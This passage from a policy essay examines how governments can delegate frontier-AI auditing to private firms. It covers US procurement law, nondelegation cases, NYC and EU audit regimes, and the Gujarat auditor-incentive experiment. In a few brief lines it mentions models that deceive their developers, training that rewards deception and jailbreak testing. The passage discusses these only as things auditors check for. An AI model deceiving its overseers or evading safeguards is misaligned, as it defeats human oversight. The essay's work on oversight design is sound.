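The model text left subpart 7.5 largely intact. Schwabe's *Part 7*, a law firm's line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, shows mostly changes of wording, such as "must" for "shall". The subpart still reserves the approval of federal licensing actions and inspections to public officials, and still lets contractors provide inspection services. Agencies must still state in writing, before they seek bids, that none of the contracted work is inherently governmental. The model text cut more from subpart 7.3, which covers competitions between federal employees and private firms for commercial work. Congress has blocked new competitions of this kind since 2008.

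The Pentagon has used the revised text since 1 February 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation*. The Pentagon's supplement is stricter about closely associated work in purchasing. A contractor may do this work only if suitable military or civilian staff can't reasonably be made available, and staff must still supervise it and perform the reserved parts themselves. This rule would affect a consultant who helps the Pentagon compare bids from AI companies more than an evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities.

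The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a formal rule proposed in June, would move the doctrine to a new subpart 37.3, alongside other rules on buying services. The council says its changes to part 37 don't alter policy in substance. Agencies still could not award a contract for an inherently governmental function, and would have to assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractors encroaching on one.

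Under the proposal, Part 37 would also bar agencies from using contracts for advisory services to get technical advice that is "readily available" from their own staff or another federal agency. AI officials could easily overlook this restriction, but an agency that wanted a private opinion on a model might have to show that CAISI couldn't readily provide one.

The proposal gave no date for a final rule, but Wiley's lawyers wrote that many people expected one to take effect in 2026. The overhaul was still under way on 1 October, when Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) confirmed that Kevin Rhodes had been asked to stay on in a limited role to help finish it.

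Policy Letter 11-01 probably still stands. The FAR Council did not withdraw the letter when it explained the move to Part 37, and the letter is a separate document with its own legal basis. But the overhaul favours removing rules that no statute requires, so an agency's lawyers should confirm the letter's status before relying on it. If the government withdrew it, the FAIR Act definition and the statutes that require special consideration for federal employees would still apply, but agencies would lose the fullest statement of the two tests and the rule on pre-emption. Part of that rule would remain in the FAR's written determination, which must emphasise how far the contract would restrict officials' discretion and accountability.

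### Whom procurement law binds

All these rules bind federal agencies that buy services, not AI companies that hire auditors. State governments have their own purchasing laws.

Subpart 7.5 also exempts services that an agency obtains by appointing someone to its staff. An agency with no one qualified to judge a cyber evaluation could therefore hire an outside expert as a temporary federal employee, who could make official decisions subject to federal ethics rules. This won't provide a whole testing team, but it could give the agency one person who understands the results.

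### When a private body holds public power

The private nondelegation doctrine is the relevant limit for an auditor that the government doesn't hire. The Supreme Court's leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most miners agree on maximum working hours that bound every other producer. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business.

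Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new coal statute. Boards of producers helped a federal commission by proposing minimum prices, which the commission could approve, reject or change. Courts still rely largely on the contrast between these two cases.

A 2008 statute told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards with a federal agency. The standards also affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses, and an arbitrator could impose a result if Amtrak and the agency disagreed. A federal appeals court in Washington struck the scheme down in 2013 as a delegation to a private company. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2015, holding that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. In 2016 the appeals court objected instead that Amtrak had a financial interest in rules it was helping to impose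 on other railways. In 2018 the same court removed the arbitrator and let the rest stand, because Amtrak could no longer impose anything without the agency's consent. A government that set up its own auditing corporation might likewise avoid the private nondelegation problem but still face the conflict-of-interest objection if the corporation profited from its own audit decisions.

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private non-profit company administers the fund and projects each quarter how much money it will need. By six votes to three, the Court rejected the argument that the FCC had handed this company the power to set the charge. It treated the company as an adviser subordinate to the FCC, which makes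 the rules and has the final say. The Court reached this conclusion even though, under FCC rules, the quarterly charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

That precedent allows private bodies to do a lot of technical work. The law is less clear on whether they may also investigate and punish, which is the issue in the horseracing cases. A 2020 statute lets a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC couldn't reject the authority's rules on policy grounds. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules.

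That satisfied the Fifth Circuit about rule-making, but in 2024 the court held that the authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional. The authority could investigate, impose fines and sue before the FTC had any say. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits disagreed and upheld the statute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. Anyone drafting an AI statute with private enforcement should check how those courts have ruled since.

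*Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if Congress gives government power to a private entity, the entity's directors must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. If courts accept this, a private AI regulator could have an unlawful board even if its relationship with its supervising agency is lawful. The argument poses much less legal risk to an auditor who only gathers evidence and advises.

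An arrangement like the one in *Carter Coal* could arise in AI. The companies that signed the Accord are to write their own internal standards and meet regularly. If Congress made their shared standards binding on smaller developers, and no agency could change them, large firms would be regulating their competitors.

### Sorting the nine oversight functions

The table applies the procurement rules to an auditor that a federal agency hires.

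| Function | What a contractor may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Draft and analyse options; officials decide | Deciding policy and the content of regulations is on the reserved list. Drafting is closely associated. |
| Designing tests | Most of the work; officials approve what counts as a pass | Choosing techniques is ordinary contractor discretion, but a pass mark can settle policy. |
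| Running tests and collecting evidence | All of it, under supervision | The definition excludes gathering information. Confidential access makes the work closely associated. |
| Judging evidence against the standard | Analyse and recommend; officials make any finding with legal effect | Advice is excluded from the definition, but pre-emption is a serious danger. |
| Deciding on release or restriction | Prepare evidence on the options | A federal decision binds the government and affects the company's property. |
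| Monitoring after release | Most of it, under supervision | This is continuous information-gathering, and probably critical for an agency with a safety mission. |
| Investigating incidents | Reconstruct technical causes | Officials must conduct any criminal investigation and exercise any power to compel evidence. |
| Enforcing | Supply technical support and expert evidence | Fines, orders and control of prosecutions exercise federal authority. |
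| Licensing auditors | Inspect auditors' work and recommend | Approving federal licensing actions is on the reserved list. Inspection services are closely associated. |

The table's classification of judging evidence is the least certain. The same report could be acceptable advice to an agency with ten qualified reviewers but could pre-empt the decision of an agency with none, so it is hard to classify a contract from its wording alone.

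The constitutional cases suggest a similar division for auditors that companies hire because a statute requires it. A private auditor can test and report without legal difficulty. A private standard or verdict can bind companies only if an agency has real power to reject or change it. Private enforcement is the function most open to challenge.

### Running a cyber-capability test

Suppose an agency hires a firm to test whether a new model can break into well-defended networks. The firm will have the model attack ten practice networks that the firm owns, and report how many the model enters.

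The nature test doesn't prevent delegation here, because a firm that attacks its own practice network with the model developer's consent exercises no sovereign power. If the developer refused to hand over the model, only an official could order it to do so, because the firm can't exercise that power under its contract.

The discretion test takes more care to apply. The firm must choose the prompts, the software tools and the number of attempts. None of these choices commits the government to anything, but together they can determine the result. For example, a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its twentieth. The agency should set limits in the contract, such as a minimum number of attempts and a rule on how much human help the model receives. The firm can still choose its methods within those limits, and should record its reasons.

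The firm's report can also pre-empt the official's decision. If the firm reports that the model entered three networks and so falls below the threshold for concern, an official needs to be able to question both the count and the conclusion. The agency should receive the logs as well as the summary, and have someone who can tell whether the model failed or the testers stopped too early. Repeating the test on two of the ten networks would be an easy way to check the result. The schedule has to leave time for this before the agency must act.

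The test is also closely associated work, because the firm will see an unreleased model. Before awarding the contract, the agency should ask whether the firm sells other services to the developer. If testing is central to the agency's mission, the work is also critical, and the agency needs employees or a second supplier who could take over. If the agency meets these conditions, a private firm can lawfully run the whole test.

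### Deciding that a model may be released

Under the Accord, the company decides on release, so procurement law has nothing to reserve.

If Congress required a federal licence before a company could release a frontier model, approving that licence would be inherently governmental, because the reserved list includes the approval of federal licensing actions. It would also meet the definition, because a refusal would keep a valuable product off the market. A contractor could test the model, organise the evidence and recommend whether to approve the licence, but an official would have to decide.

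The official would also need a real choice. The agency might allow release, delay it, restrict the model to selected customers, or require better safeguards and another test. A contractor's report that only supports "release" or "don't release" narrows that choice before the official sees it. The policy letter directs agencies to check, before awarding a contract, that the contractor's role won't stop senior managers from developing other options. For a release decision, that means asking the contractor for evidence about each realistic option.

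An agency cannot save time by automatically licensing any model that a contractor scores below an announced level. Approving licensing actions is on the reserved list, so an official must approve each one and needs to be able to refuse when the score looks wrong. The discretion test alone might permit automatic licensing, because officials would have fixed the rule in advance.

Congress could instead forbid release until an auditor hired by the company certified the model. Under the constitutional cases, the legally safest design would let an agency review the certificate afresh and overturn the auditor's verdict, favourable or not, before it took effect. *Consumers' Research* suggests that a rule approving certificates automatically unless the agency objected within a fixed period could also survive a challenge. That rule would still be a poor design for dangerous models, because an understaffed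 agency would end up approving every certificate it had no time to read.

### Is the doctrine too vague to be useful?

Legal scholars have complained for decades that these limits are weak. Paul Verkuil argued in *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007) that the government was contracting out decisions that only accountable officials should make. Martha Minow's *Outsourcing Power* (2005), about military contractors, warned that private contracting could escape the ordinary checks on public power. In *The Private Role in Public Governance* (2000), Jody Freeman was sceptical of the constitutional doctrine because courts rarely use it. She looked instead to contracts, procedures and other practical ways to hold private bodies to account.

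The record gives them a good deal of support. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute under the private nondelegation doctrine since *Carter Coal*. The policy letter expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service points out that even a ruling that a function is inherently governmental under a constitutional test would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out. Definitions of the term have also multiplied, and the explanations and lists differ across the FAIR Act, White House guidance and the FAR. Contractors' immunity from lawsuits raises a separate accountability problem.

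The doctrine can still work as a checklist without much help from courts. It makes an agency divide a contract into separate tasks, put in writing that none is reserved, and consider whether its own staff can judge the result. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy recommends analysing work task by task because one function may contain some tasks that only officials can do and others that anyone can. These steps are worth taking before the agency signs an evaluation contract, because they are much harder once a contractor has become indispensable.

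But the agency that wants the contract also fills in the checklist and determines that the contract is lawful. The White House budget office may review that determination but doesn't have to. An AI agency that is short of testers will be tempted to overstate how well it supervises its contractors. The doctrine therefore offers weak protection against an agency that is willing to give up control, though it is a reasonable guide for one that wants to keep it.

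### A constitutional limit in Finland

Under section 124 of Finland's constitution, anyone other than a public authority may perform a public administrative task only if a statute provides for it. The delegation must be necessary for performing the task appropriately, and must not endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good governance. Tasks that involve significant exercise of public power must stay with public authorities. These rules apply regardless of who pays the private body. A parliamentary committee examines bills for compliance with the constitution before they become law, so the question of whether a task can be delegated arises earlier than it usually does in American courts.

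Finland would probably reach the American result for most of the nine functions. Fining a developer looks like a significant exercise of public power, while running a test for a regulator usually doesn't. Finland also has less to decide because, under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The main difference is that Finnish law requires delegation to be necessary, which US procurement law generally doesn't. A Finnish government that wanted private auditors to perform a public task would have to explain to parliament why they were needed. A shortage of public testers might be a good enough reason.

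## Writing the standard before handing over the judgement

Suppose an auditor finds that a model's safeguards blocked 97 of 100 attempts to get help with writing malware. Whether that is enough depends on how much extra malware the public should tolerate in exchange for a useful model, and technical skill can't settle that. If the law requires only "adequate safeguards", the auditor has to make policy by choosing the pass mark, or let the company make it by asking what the company considers adequate.

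A government can therefore safely delegate the judging of evidence only if it has first made the important choices itself in a written standard. The discretion test in US procurement law requires much the same for federal contractors, but its reasoning applies equally to auditors that companies hire. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standardised tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI.

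A usable standard specifies what to audit, how to measure it, and what result is good enough. Two existing laws require outside audits of algorithms but do not fully specify these things, and under both, the companies being audited have decided much of the rest.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

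The law defines the main calculation precisely. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a convention called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing that number and notifying candidates, although other discrimination laws still apply.

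The law is much looser about which tools it covers. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Coverage therefore depends on how an employer makes decisions, and the employer judges that itself. Two employers can use identical software and only one will need an audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

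The rules also leave auditors to decide whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, and how to interpret the evidence, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers complied. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

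These counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a breach from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months, but nobody knows how many the law required.

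The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a good reason to hide bad results, though this doesn't prove that they did. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, but publishing a low ratio could help someone win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

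In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that offers AI audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

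The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that violations were widespread.

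The gap between one problem and 17 reflects careless checking as well as loose drafting, since the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook. But better inspectors would solve only part of the problem, because to show that an employer needed an audit, they would still have to prove how much weight its managers gave to a score. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even a somewhat arbitrary one. A law on frontier models could likewise tie the duty to be audited to something a company can't easily redescribe, such as the computing power used in training, rather than to the company's own opinion of whether its model is dangerous.

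### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is clear about who needs an audit. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations.

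Some duties that the auditors check are narrow, such as keeping the documents behind a risk assessment for three years. Others are very broad. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess "systemic risks" to things like public health and civic discourse, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Smaller firms carried out the other two, with FTI Consulting auditing X and Holistic AI auditing Wikipedia (Tech Policy Press, *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*).

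Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes how EY set its benchmarks for Facebook. EY copied the text of the Act and, where one existed, added the "management's definition", which was Facebook's reading of the legal term. For example, Facebook took handling users' complaints "without undue delay" to mean within 72 hours. It counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content once they had seven violations in a year, a threshold Holznagel considers surprisingly generous to offenders. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case where EY explained that one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

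Using the company's definitions can hide a breach. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them. Campaign groups complained that on Facebook and Instagram this choice didn't stay switched on. EY's reports did not raise the problem, and Holznagel suspects this is because EY never worked out what a real choice would require. FTI did somewhat better in its audit of X. It used readability tests to judge whether the platform's terms were in plain language, and disclosed the benchmark so that readers could disagree with it.

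Audits of the same duty also varied from platform to platform. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, looking at rules on explaining recommendations, profiling minors for advertising, and advertising that uses sensitive personal data. The auditors' methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth. Most of their techniques came from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, and showed only whether a control worked at the time of the audit.

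Solarova and colleagues cite research showing what these techniques can miss. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who confirmed only that TikTok provides explanations would have passed it.

On systemic risks, most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process, and most of their conclusions were positive or positive with comments. Only X received negative conclusions. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusion on some of these duties because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended giving no conclusion in such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert thinks the auditors also feared liability if the Commission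 later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding conclusions on these duties.

FTI had judged X even on duties that were under investigation. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO, a member of the coalition, for the second year's audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

The auditors were apparently willing to criticise a client, but seldom on questions for which the law gave them no benchmark. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative overall reports for 18 of the 19 services in the first year. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that 11% of opinions were negative in the first year and 6% in the second. Since only X received negative conclusions on systemic risk, most services must have failed on other duties.

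The Commission has since criticised some of the same platforms over duties that their auditors skipped in the first year. KPMG gave no conclusion on whether TikTok protected minors adequately, and in July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet safety standards for minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). EY gave no conclusion on how Facebook assessed and reduced systemic risks. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram or taken effective measures against it. The Commission added that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments.

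The finding against Meta is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. EY reached no conclusion, so the finding doesn't show that EY was wrong, but it does suggest that the audit contributed little on a very important question. An official benchmark might have helped, because an auditor who fails a client is safer citing a published rule than its own interpretation of "effective".

### What the standards for frontier AI leave open

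Several documents could serve as standards for auditing frontier models, but most describe how auditors or companies should work without defining what result is acceptable.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and openness. These conditions help a government decide whether to trust a test result, but not whether a model with that result is safe enough to release.

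The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures that an organisation should have. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence and conduct of the bodies that certify organisations against the first. Together they suit a governance audit well. But each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies could accept very different risks. A government that relied on the certificate alone would be accepting the company's own criteria, much as EY used "management's definition".

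OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors in September 2026. They rest on two definitions, which Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the safety case, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. They would also test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

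This is a better starting point than a general promise of safety, because an assessor can disprove a specific claim. But OpenAI writes the safety case, so it decides first how much remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor who disagrees has no outside rule to cite.

The White House Accord is vaguer still, because its timetable doesn't define the "minimum internal standards" that companies are to adopt. A rule that requires "appropriate" testing before each release might qualify as such a standard.

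The Accord also doesn't say what makes an assessment independent. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, proposes filling that gap with minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of assessors' work, and reports that state what the assessor left out. These would all help customers and regulators, but even a highly qualified and fully independent assessor would need a pass mark. Desai also wants assessors to use "defined criteria", but the value of those criteria depends mainly on who defines them.

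Research on AI auditing is often just as vague about the auditor. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on auditing how AI models work with the software, people and organisations around them. More than half never use the term "auditor", and most of the others don't specify the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. About two-thirds describe several roles sharing the work, which often makes it unclear who is responsible for the result. The review excluded ISO standards and covered only literature found by late 2024, so it misses some of the documents most likely to define an auditor.

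The table shows who makes each choice under the two laws and the documents for frontier AI.

| Standard | Who decides what it covers | Who decides how to measure | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In practice, the employer | The city, for the main calculation | Nobody |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risks | The EU and the Commission | The auditor, often using the platform's benchmarks | The auditor at first; the Commission if it takes up the case |
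| AEF-1 | The evaluator and the company | The evaluator | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | The company, with checks by a certifier | The company |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | OpenAI and the assessor | OpenAI, though the assessor may disagree |
| White House Accord | The companies, within broad headings | The company and its auditor | The company |

### Why a fixed standard can also fail

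A detailed standard can go out of date quickly. A rule written for chatbots might require auditors to type in 500 dangerous questions. That test would reveal little about a model that works for days with its own software tools, and a developer could train the model to refuse those particular questions. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or lag behind the industry. Solarova and colleagues, who criticise the inconsistency of the platform audits, also warn that too much standardisation would produce rules too rigid to adapt to different platforms.

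These are good reasons not to prescribe every step of a test, but weaker reasons to leave the goal vague, because vagueness can also lead to box-ticking. The platform auditors had no benchmark for reducing a systemic risk, so they checked whether the paperwork existed.

Holznagel argues for a larger role in which auditors interpret the law themselves, even if they reach different answers, much as lower courts do. On this view, their disagreements would help regulators and the public work out what the law should mean. That could work for the Digital Services Act, because the Commission can eventually decide which reading is right. No public body has that role for the Accord, so the disagreements would continue and companies could choose the auditor with the most convenient reading.

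A better solution is to fix the outcome and leave the methods open. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this: a standardised audit process in which auditors choose specific methods and change the scope as problems emerge. They also want auditors to define metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. That makes sense for technical measures, but a public body should set the acceptable level of risk. They partly provide for this by giving the government final approval of the standards that a new supervisory body would write.

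For the malware safeguards, officials might require that skilled attackers with 200 hours of access get working malware on at most two of 100 tasks. (The numbers are illustrative.) The auditor would recruit the attackers and choose their techniques, which could change with every new model. The tasks would stay secret so that the developer couldn't train on them. Officials would still need to explain what "working" means, ideally with examples of answers that pass and fail. If an auditor met a case the examples didn't cover, the agency would decide it and publish its reasoning so that other auditors could apply the same rule.

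Such a standard also needs an expiry date. Two in 100 might be tolerable while the malware is crude but far too many once a model can write malware that spreads by itself. If the standard lapsed after six months unless officials renewed it, they would have to reconsider the number. Individual audit results should expire too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a finding automatically become invalid when one of its key assumptions no longer holds, for example because the company has changed the model.

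Some outcomes are too poorly understood for a standard of this kind. Nobody can yet say what test result would show that a model won't deceive its developers in a situation they haven't thought of. A test with a pass mark would look precise, but it would mostly measure how the model behaves in situations the testers had thought of. In these cases, a government can delegate collecting the evidence but should keep the judgement. Officials would decide each case and publish their reasons, and a standard could develop from those decisions. This is slower than hiring an auditor to give a verdict, and it works only if the officials understand the evidence.

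## Choosing who selects and pays the auditor

Even a precise standard doesn't guarantee an honest report. Suppose the standard lets attackers complete at most two of 100 malware tasks, as in the earlier example, and they complete five in the audit. The auditor knows five is over the limit, but may report two if reporting five would lose it the client.

The strength of that temptation depends largely on who selects the auditor and who pays. A government can decide these separately. For example, a regulator could pick the auditor and bill the company, or a company could pick an auditor who works for free. An AI company that both selects and pays can reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, without ever asking for leniency.

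### What a false pass is worth

Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $10 million from an AI company over the next few years, and would lose that income if it failed the company's model. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being detected, a $200 million penalty would cost the firm $10 million on average, so the penalty must exceed $200 million to make honesty more profitable. If the chance of detection is 50%, any penalty above $20 million is enough.

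In general, the penalty must exceed the protected income divided by the chance of detection. This assumes the firm keeps the income even if someone exposes the false pass. If exposure also cost it the whole $10 million, the thresholds would be $190 million and $10 million.

Few AI evaluators could pay a penalty of $200 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. An organisation of that size would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so raising the penalty further wouldn't deter it. A government can do more by using back-checks, which raise the chance of detection, or by taking the choice of auditor away from the company, which makes a false pass worth less to the auditor.

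Auditors can also favour a client without noticing it. A penalty for lying does little to prevent this, but ending the auditor's financial tie to the client may still help.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit system for some factories but not others.

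Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, the factories, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

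The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
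- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

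Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their airborne particle readings were especially suspicious. They reported 73% of these at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The back-checks found 59% over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

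Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator mostly reserved closures and power cuts for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction,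 because it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings count for less.

Random assignment, the fixed fee from a central pool and the back-checks all began together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether any would work alone. Reported pollution at the affected plants jumped when accuracy pay began a year later. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the evidence is weaker than for the whole package because accuracy pay began at the same time for every plant under the new system.

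Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks, assignment and adequate fees depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors weren't assigned, those with a reputation for leniency would still win clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work will skip some of it.

An AI regulator could copy much of this, but not all. Back-checks work well for pollution because a second team can take the same reading by the same method. A second team could also repeat a malware test on the same version of a model, but would struggle to repeat a judgement about a company's safety culture. Gujarat's plants also cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down. The White House Accord has no such penalty, so a board of directors might learn of a danger from an honest audit without the company changing what it does. The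 experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Car inspections and factory audits

Fixing the fee isn't enough to prevent lenient inspections if the customer still chooses the inspector. New York State sets the price of a vehicle-emissions test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers can choose any licensed private garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, even after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a facility passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

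Garages had a strong reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a loyal driver's repairs are worth far more than the test fee. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government, didn't become more lenient when there were more testing facilities nearby. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. Bennett and colleagues didn't retest any cars, so they inferred leniency from pass rates, but the difference between garages that served the public and facilities that tested only their own vehicles is hard to explain another way.

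A common recommendation for AI is to have a large and varied pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues support this because a few repeat auditors may lack the necessary range of skills or all miss the same problem. But if AI companies choose their own auditors, each new audit firm also gives them another chance to find a lenient one, so a larger pool is safer when someone else chooses the auditor.

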